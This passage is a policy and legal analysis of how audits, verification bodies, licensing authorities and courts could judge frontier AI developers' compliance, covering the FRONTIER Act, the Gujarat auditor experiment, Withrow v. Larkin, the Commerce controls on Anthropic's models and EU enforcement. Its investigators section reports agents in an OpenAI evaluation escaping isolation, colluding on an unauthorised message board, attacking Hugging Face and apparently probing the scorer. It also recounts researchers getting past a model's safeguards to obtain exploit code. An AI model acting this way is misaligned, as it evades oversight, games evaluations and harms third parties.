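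A statute or contract could give a reviewer's opinion more force, for example by making the reviewer's findings of fact stand unless the developer disproved them in court.

### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the reviewer's job. It mainly discusses reviews that a company commissions voluntarily, as Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do. It sets out several options for each practical question, then combines them into a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach.

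Homewood and colleagues' candidates for reviewer include law firms, security auditors, the four biggest accounting firms, and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research. An accounting firm knows how to trace a decision through a company's records, but may not notice that engineers ran a hacking test with the wrong settings. An evaluation firm is more likely to notice the settings, but may not know how to trace the decision. Homewood and colleagues would accept an accounting firm alone for the minimalist review, but would add an evaluation firm or other experts for the other reviews.

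The reviewer's access matters at least as much. A minimalist review covers documents about how the company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts. Those documents would show that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but not whether the group saw the test results before a particular release. A more ambitious review adds internal reports and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one also covers codebases and monitoring systems.

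A reviewer can apply the framework's wording directly, or first translate it into a list of controls and check whether each is in place. For example, "We restrict access to model weights" might become a requirement that two people approve every download. The list makes the review more consistent, but whoever writes it decides much of what the framework means. Wang and colleagues had the same power when they split the White House commitments into 30 indicators. A developer and its reviewer could reduce later arguments by agreeing on the list before the review begins.

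Under the minimalist approach, the company tells the public only that a review took place. Under the more ambitious approach, the public learns the overall result, and under the comprehensive one it gets a summary report, while people such as officials receive the details privately. If the reviewer finds that the company broke its framework, the company delays nothing under the minimalist approach. Even under the comprehensive approach, it delays only certain actions until it complies in key areas.

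Both of the stronger approaches call for a review every 12 months. An annual review is better suited to checking a company's general procedures than to settling a dispute over one release, since developers often replace a model within a year. Homewood and colleagues also list reviews prompted by an event, and a review before each major release would be more useful for such disputes, though it would cost more.

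Reviews are likely to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Studies of auditing in other fields have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. A review could also reassure competitors. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, so evidence that the rival is complying removes one reason to relax them.

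The first drawback is that a reviewer who can inspect a developer's defences can also leak them. One study cited by Homewood and colleagues counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers many sorts of third parties, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors are to blame. Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens or by keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

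Reviews also take money and staff time, which smaller companies may struggle to spare. Employees may censor themselves if they know that a reviewer will read their messages. Reviewers can also be wrong. If a reviewer clears a company that broke its framework, regulators and customers may be less alert than they would have been with no review at all.

### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make compliance reviews compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan might go ahead without him on a revised version, which would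 also require audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, so the July text is useful mainly as the most detailed draft available.

Under that text, a developer counts as "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the content of these frameworks, so a company would have less freedom to write one that is easy to satisfy.

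Each year the developer would hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff in charge of the framework had real authority. The lead auditor would sign the results.

The auditor and a court would apply slightly different standards. The developer must comply with its framework, but the auditor reports on *substantial* compliance. If a developer skipped one required test on one of its nine models, an auditor might reasonably find that it had substantially complied. The attorney general could still sue over the missing test, and the developer would no doubt cite the audit in its defence. The bill doesn't specify how much weight the judge should give the audit.

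A developer could also amend its framework during the year. It would have 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons, as under California's SB 53. The auditor would have to work out which version applied on the day of each release.

Under the bill, the auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems that the job reasonably requires. But the developer could insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and could restrict taking notes or keeping copies. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but without a copy of a log, the auditor may be unable to prove what the log showed if the developer later denies it. The developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a model plus five years, but this part of the bill has no similar rule for the evidence behind the report.

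Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the attorney general. Attorneys general of states that have opted in would also get the redacted copy. The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy as well, but the attorney general has a right only to the redacted one. She could presumably obtain the redacted material during a lawsuit, but she may need it earlier to decide whether to sue.

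### The verification cycle

The bill would also require "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months, to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. IVOs already featured in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws.

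The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would start a fixed timetable:

- On day 0 the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, including any corrections that it recommends.
- By day 14 the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry them out.
- Within seven more days the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
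- By day 30 the developer sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's main findings and its opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

The developer and the government both receive the report on day 0, so the developer can't delay a bad report or negotiate over its wording before the government reads it.

If new information undermines an earlier assessment, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report, and a similar exchange follows over 21 days. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

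The standard that the IVO would apply is much less precise than the timetable. The IVO would decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An IVO might have to weigh a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an engineered epidemic against faster drug discovery and cheaper software. It could test how much a model helps with dangerous biology, but deciding how many new drugs justify that risk is a matter of judgement, so two honest IVOs with the same evidence could easily disagree.

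The developer's day-30 report must summarise the IVO's determination of whether the developer conformed to its framework, although the bill's list of what an assessment must contain doesn't mention such a determination. A very large developer would therefore get an opinion on its compliance from both the annual auditor and the IVO. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't specify which should prevail if they disagree.

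### Disputed findings and ignored corrections

Under the bill, the Under Secretary or an attorney general can request a review if they think a developer has redacted too much of an assessment. The Under Secretary must then decide within 30 days, reading the full report in private first if necessary.

A developer that thinks a finding is wrong has no equivalent. Suppose an IVO reports that an attacker could steal a model's weights through a supplier's account, and the developer says it closed that account in March. The developer can say this in its 14-day response, and the IVO will give an opinion a week later, but the IVO is then judging an objection to its own work.

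The nearest thing to an appeal is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The developer could ask for one but could not require it, and the bill doesn't specify which finding to accept if the second IVO contradicts the first. The Under Secretary could settle that by regulation, since the bill allows any further rules that the licensing system reasonably needs. A court could also hear the developer's objection if the case went to court. Until then the finding would stand, and the developer would have to publish a summary of it within 30 days.

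A second apparent gap concerns a developer that accepts the findings but ignores the recommended correction. The bill lists the parts of the verification section whose violation carries a penalty. They cover failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing the reporting steps and refusing an extra assessment, and there is also a penalty for misrepresentation in the day-30 report. Carrying out a correction is not on the list. (The list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer could hardly violate. It leaves out the next one, on keeping records, so this may be a drafting slip.)

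Other parts of the bill narrow the gap:

- Compliance with the framework is a separate duty with its own penalty. If the IVO recommends a safeguard that the framework already requires, a developer that refuses is probably breaking that duty.
- The Under Secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These could make some corrections compulsory. But only IVOs hold licences under the bill, so the rules may be meant for them rather than for developers.
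- The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check whether a developer has carried out its corrections.
- A developer that promises a correction without intending to make it may be liable for misrepresentation. If it changes its mind later, the IVO must report that the promise is no longer accurate.

A developer could also openly decline, writing that it had considered the correction and would do nothing. The IVO would then call the response inadequate, and the Under Secretary would receive that opinion by day 30. But the bill gives the government no obvious way to force the developer to make the correction if the framework didn't already require it, no regulation made it compulsory, and the danger was not yet imminent.

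Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, identified much the same weakness when the bill was introduced. It called for a fuller range of tools to act "upstream", so that the government could push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Its reading of the bill may still be right, but Fathom developed the IVO model and promotes it across the United States, so it has an interest in making IVOs' opinions count for more.

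Leaving the recommendations unenforced has some merit. If an IVO could compel any change it wanted, a private company would be writing safety rules for its competitors' customers and everyone else, under a standard as loose as whether benefits outweigh risks. A middle course would let the Under Secretary turn a recommendation into an order after hearing the developer's objections. The order would come from a public official, and a court could review it.

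### Illinois and California

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, that will require outside audits from 2028, so no court has yet had to decide how much those audits prove.

The FRONTIER Act might displace that duty before it begins. The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". But her November outline instead sets a federal minimum and lets more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective. If Illinois gave auditors better access but the federal law required more frequent reports, a case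 could be made for either.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have joined voluntarily, in return for some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. That protection would give a developer a reason to submit to an audit, but also a reason to look for an easy one. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out that an auditor has a bad record, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing that auditor.

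### Investigators and embedded evaluators

Annual audits and six-monthly assessments suit routine checks, but after an incident someone may need to find out quickly what happened. The best example so far is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

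An adjudicator could rely on the numbers more confidently than on the conclusion about motive. Another investigator with the same logs could recount the messages and should get roughly the same total. Inferring what 700 AI agents were trying to do means interpreting what they wrote, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

Neither finding shows whether OpenAI broke a promise or a law. To decide that, someone would have to compare the facts with a specific duty, such as the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires when OpenAI uses a model internally. California will still have to prove the claims of deception and public nuisance in its lawsuit over the incident, but METR's work could save the court months of argument about how many agents took part.

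METR presumably needed records that only OpenAI held to investigate the agents' reasoning. If so, it depended on the cooperation of the company it was investigating, as it had when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this dependence for very large developers, because the Under Secretary could order an assessment after a critical safety incident, and the developer would have to give the IVO access.

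Outsiders can also establish the facts by being present before anything goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator might notice that a model behaves differently in everyday use than in formal tests. She could also see how a decision developed, including what engineers said before lawyers rewrote a memo. But her evidence would be of little use in a later dispute unless she could keep records and report to someone outside the company without its permission.

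Working with the same people every day also makes it harder to stay independent of them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to another site within seven years. Those inspectors are government employees with legal powers, while a voluntary pledge lets the developer decide whom to admit and when the arrangement ends.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

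Auditors with good access may still give the answer their client wants. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing who chose and paid the auditors would make their reports more accurate.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client. The researchers took 473 plants and left about half under the old system. For the others they made several changes together:

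- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool instead of letting the plants pay.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system to test its auditors' honesty. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors had invented them.

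Auditors under the new arrangements were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. Plants with the new audits also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut them most. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

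The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeated measurements at the same time. Copying only one of them may not have the same effect.

The AI schemes have few of these features:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Does anyone repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Seldom |
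| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A common pool | Yes, at a random sample of plants |
| Voluntary compliance review | The developer | The developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The bill has no procedure for it |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | If the Under Secretary orders it |

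The White House Accord belongs with the voluntary reviews, since the companies that signed it hire their own auditors.

The FRONTIER Act does more to prevent conflicts of interest than a comparison with Gujarat's old audit system might suggest. A developer may not hire an annual auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. IVOs must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and a government watchdog would report each year on whether they still are. But auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please a plant's owner even without shares in the plant, if they wanted to be rehired the next year. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove that incentive either. Nothing in the U.S. House text stops a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report.

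The bill relies instead on the threat that an IVO will lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer then failed to make. This rewards IVOs for reporting weaknesses, which might counteract their wish to keep clients happy. It might also lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

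The threat works only if someone discovers the IVO's mistakes. In Gujarat, a technician could measure the same chimney again a few weeks later. If an IVO wrongly approves weak safeguards, nobody may find out for years, because most weak safeguards don't lead to a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment, but the bill doesn't require any, so an IVO could reasonably expect most of its reports to go unchecked.

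The bill's immunity clause considerably limits verifiers' accountability for "real-world outcomes", which Fathom praises as a strength of the IVO model. If an AI model that an IVO approved causes a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept work in which one error could bankrupt them. But the clause also protects careless IVOs, so keeping them honest depends almost entirely on the licence.

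Congress could copy the Gujarat features without much redesign. The bill already has large developers pay fees for a public register, and a similar charge could pay for audits. The Under Secretary could then assign an IVO from the licensed list and have a second one repeat a random sample of the work. Repetition would suit tests and compliance checks best. Two IVOs can compare what they found in the same log, but a disagreement about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks isn't evidence that either was dishonest.

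A developer would object that random assignment forces it to show its secrets to a firm it hasn't vetted. The licensing authority could do the vetting, and the developer could still reject a firm that works for a direct competitor. The shortage of qualified firms is a more serious obstacle. If only three or four can do the work, assigning them at random will change little, and preventing a developer from dismissing its assigned firm may matter more.

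## The licensing authority as judge of its own licence

Once an auditor or evaluator has supplied the facts, most licensing laws leave the first ruling on breach to the licensing authority. A state medical board, for example, grants a doctor's licence, investigates complaints about her and decides whether to suspend her. She can usually challenge the decision in court, but judges tend to accept the board's view of the facts, so its ruling often settles the matter.

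In the example of a licence for 1,000 users, the authority wrote the limit, its inspectors counted 5,000 people using the model, and its director would decide whether that was a breach. This is hard to reconcile with the maxim that no one should judge their own case. Legislators have mostly kept the arrangement anyway and added procedures to make it fairer.

### How a US agency withdraws a licence

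If Congress created a federal licence for AI models without a special procedure for revoking it, the applicable rule would be section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

Before opening proceedings, the authority would have to send the developer a written notice of the "facts or conduct" that might justify withdrawal. A letter alleging only a breach of condition 4 would probably not be enough, because the developer cannot answer the complaint without knowing that it is about 4,000 extra accounts in May.

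The developer would then get a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance", which would give it two defences. It could demonstrate compliance by showing that the 5,000 accounts belonged to 950 people who had each opened several. Or it could achieve compliance by cutting off 4,000 users, and keep its licence even though it had broken the condition. A developer that has already published its model's weights could not use the second defence.

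Section 558(c) doesn't prescribe a hearing for withdrawals, so the law that creates the licence determines whether the developer gets one. If that law calls for a formal hearing, section 557 lets the developer propose findings and object to a draft decision, and it requires the authority to give reasons on every material issue. It also bars interested people outside the authority from privately discussing the merits of the case with the officials who will decide it, so a rival developer couldn't phone the director to complain.

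The authority can skip the notice and the chance to comply in two situations, one of which is a wilful breach. This exception is easy to apply when a developer admits it ignored the limit, but many disputes are partly about the developer's state of mind. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an authority that thought OpenAI's reading of its own framework was an excuse could have called the breach wilful and skipped the notice.

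The other exception covers cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A model helping someone to attack a hospital plainly qualifies. But "interest" is broad, and the authority decides first whether the exception applies. A court can disagree later, but by then the developer may have lost months of business.

Section 558(c) also stops an authority from ending a licence by failing to decide a renewal application. If the developer applies on time, its licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the authority decides.

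### *Withrow v. Larkin*

The Administrative Procedure Act partly separates the investigator from the judge. In a 1950 deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that one of the Act's fundamental purposes was to curb the combination of the two roles in one person. In formal proceedings, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help to decide it, but the rule exempts the heads of the agency. The director of an AI authority could therefore approve an investigation and then decide the case, although the engineer who counted the users would have to stay out of the decision.

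The leading case on whether a licensing authority can fairly judge a case it has investigated is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical board, made up of practising physicians, investigated whether he had worked under a false name, let an unlicensed doctor operate and split fees. It heard witnesses in a closed session, which Larkin's lawyer could attend but without cross-examining anyone. The board then called a second hearing to decide whether to suspend Larkin's licence. He argued that a board that had investigated him could not judge him fairly, and a lower court agreed.

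The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Byron White wrote that anyone who makes this objection must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in the officials. They must show that, given ordinary human weakness, the combination of roles creates too great a risk of actual bias. White pointed out that judges do something similar all the time. A judge may issue an arrest warrant after finding only that there is probable cause to believe someone committed a crime, and then preside over the trial.

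Under *Withrow*, a party can still object in particular cases. White wrote that the risk of bias is too high when the adjudicator has a financial interest in the result or when the accused has personally abused or criticised the adjudicator. He also distinguished an earlier case in which a judge questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then tried them himself. That judge had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which nobody could cross-examine. An AI authority could have the same problem if its director watched a classified demonstration of a model and then ruled on the developer's licence.

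Wisconsin's board also had less power than a typical AI licensing proposal would give. It could suspend a doctor for three months at a time, and no more than twice in a row. Permanent revocation required a separate action. The Court was therefore not approving a system in which one body could investigate a licence holder and then permanently close its business, although its reasoning was broad enough to cover many agencies with that power.

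*Withrow* may also be less secure than it was. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that a 2016 Supreme Court decision, *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, raises a substantial question about it. The Court held in *Williams* that it was unconstitutional for a state judge to help decide a death-penalty case that he had approved as a prosecutor decades earlier. An agency head who votes to charge a company and then judges the charge is in a somewhat similar position. But *Williams* did not address agencies, and *Withrow* remains the law for now.

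The Court decided only that combining the roles is constitutional. White called the argument against combining them "substantial" and noted that Congress had separated them to different degrees in different agencies.

### Expertise, speed and secrets

There are three main arguments for letting an AI licensing authority judge its own licences. One is expertise. Its staff would have tested dozens of models, so they could tell whether 94 refusals out of 100 was normal or alarming, while a judge might see one such case in a career. They would also know what the authority had meant by "reliably refuse", although relying on that knowledge could be unfair to a developer who had reasonably understood the phrase differently.

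An authority that can rule on a breach itself can also act faster, because it doesn't have to persuade anybody else first. This matters if each day of delay lets more people misuse the model.

The third is secret evidence. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign hacking unit has found a way past a model's safeguards. Officials with security clearances can act on the report without revealing its source or disclosing the method at a public hearing. Courts can also hear evidence in private, but the officials already have the clearances and the technical staff.

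The main arguments against are capture, retaliation and the authority's wish to defend its own earlier decisions.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, or some of them. An authority that supervises four or five developers would depend on them for information, and its engineers might hope to work for them. It could also favour established companies by being strict with their rivals. In a 1973 case that *Withrow* cites, independent optometrists controlled Alabama's licensing board and stood to gain business if it revoked the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain. The Supreme Court agreed that their financial interest disqualified them.

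Retaliation is harder to prove. A developer that criticises the authority may need its approval a month later. If the licence requires "adequate safeguards", an official who wants to find a breach can probably find one. Fear of this may be enough to keep a developer quiet.

An authority may also be slow to admit a mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and the European Union the day after that. The FAA at first said that it had found no basis to do so, then grounded the aircraft on the third day. It explained that it had been waiting for data linking the two crashes. That was a reasonable explanation, but an agency that had not certified the aircraft would have found it easier to act without the data. The same reluctance can harm a developer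 if the authority has already shut its model down and would have to admit that it overreacted.

Secrecy makes all three problems worse because, without access to the evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the authority's decision is sound, vindictive or the result of regulatory capture.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

The United States had no AI licensing system in June 2026, but for 18 days the Commerce Department used a power very similar to the power to withdraw a licence.

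On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that instructed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework would let developers ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

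The order disclaims any intention to authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary framework, and another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for breaking its promise not to license.

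On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

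Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter" on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that such a letter tells a company it needs an export licence for something it could previously export without one. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone.

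Anthropic objected that the finding was trivial, saying that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that every model Anthropic had tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code. If that is right, restricting Fable alone did little to stop anyone from finding or exploiting those flaws. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment to compare it with.

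The administration gave several reasons for its action. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that Chinese and Russian military intelligence officers could exploit the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials also claimed Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal basis but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services.

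Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for that evaluation.

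Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers later tested both its original safeguards and its improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, because safeguards can be very strong and still not strong enough for what they protect. But it suggests that the dispute was about how much protection was enough, for which the government had published no standard.

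### How the controls ended

Two weeks of daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter on 26 June that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He attached a list of the partners and reserved the right to change it at any time. The restrictions on Fable remained.

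Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

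- Detect and address security risks proactively.
- Cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- Report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

Anthropic was not under any conditions on 12 June, so nobody had accused it of breaching one. After 30 June it was under conditions, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick judged whether it had met them. If a researcher found a new way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic might fix it but consider it too minor to report. Lutnick could then decide that Anthropic had failed to cooperate, and he could restore the controls that evening. Anthropic would find it hard to show he was wrong, because words such as "proactively" leave him so much discretion.

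Anthropic would also have trouble challenging an export-control decision. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts these decisions from section 558(c) and from the provisions that normally let a company challenge an agency in court. The two exceptions mainly concern penalties. (Section 558(c) might not have helped in June anyway, since Anthropic had no licence for the government to withdraw.) A company can still argue that the Secretary exceeded the powers Congress gave him or violated the Constitution.

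Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, tried the first of these arguments in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The argument had some support. Mayer Brown notes that the export-control bureau had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. But Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion, the firm's client, dropped the case once access returned. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

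That may well happen again, because Commerce can impose controls immediately and lift them before a judge rules, which leaves the legal question unresolved.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

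Formally, OpenAI made this decision itself. It had received a request, not an order, so there was nothing to appeal. But a company that ignored such a request would be taking a considerable risk. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

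*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the episode amounts to licensing without a statute. The liberal think tank, which strongly opposes Trump, reports that officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It worries that a president could use secret rules to punish a company he dislikes, or to give one political party early access to a model before an election. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and judicial review. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be one version of this.

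The suspicion of retaliation has some basis. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that this led to some speculation that the government was targeting the company. There is also evidence against retaliation, since Amazon's report was real, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI also had to delay a launch. Outsiders can't settle the question from what the government has released. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to address it.

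Members of Congress also criticised the process. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter of 18 June, called the move a significant new use of export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. He did not think that more regulation meant more national security.

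The administration's best argument is that it had only old laws to deal with a new danger. It could either wait for Congress, which still has not passed a frontier AI law, or use a power designed for semiconductors and machine tools. That argument justifies acting quickly in June better than keeping the framework secret in August. Officials can publish a procedure, including who decides and how a company can object, without revealing the NSA's test questions. Crowell & Moring sees September's White House Accord as a turn towards lighter regulation, but the Accord left Commerce's export powers intact.

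### The European Commission

The European Union also lets one body investigate a developer and rule on the breach, but it published the procedure in advance. Its AI Act does not require a licence to release a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. It does impose duties on the developer, such as documenting the model and, for the most powerful ones, assessing and reducing "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. (Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

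A disputed case would go roughly as follows:

1. Information. The Commission asks the developer for documents. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer first.
2. Evaluation. If the documents don't settle whether the developer complied, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access, including to source code.
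3. Hearing. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission requires it to do anything. In an urgent case the hearing can come afterwards. Before a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and let the developer answer them.
4. Decision. The Commission can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept commitments from the developer and make them binding. If the breach was intentional or negligent, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
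5. Review. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

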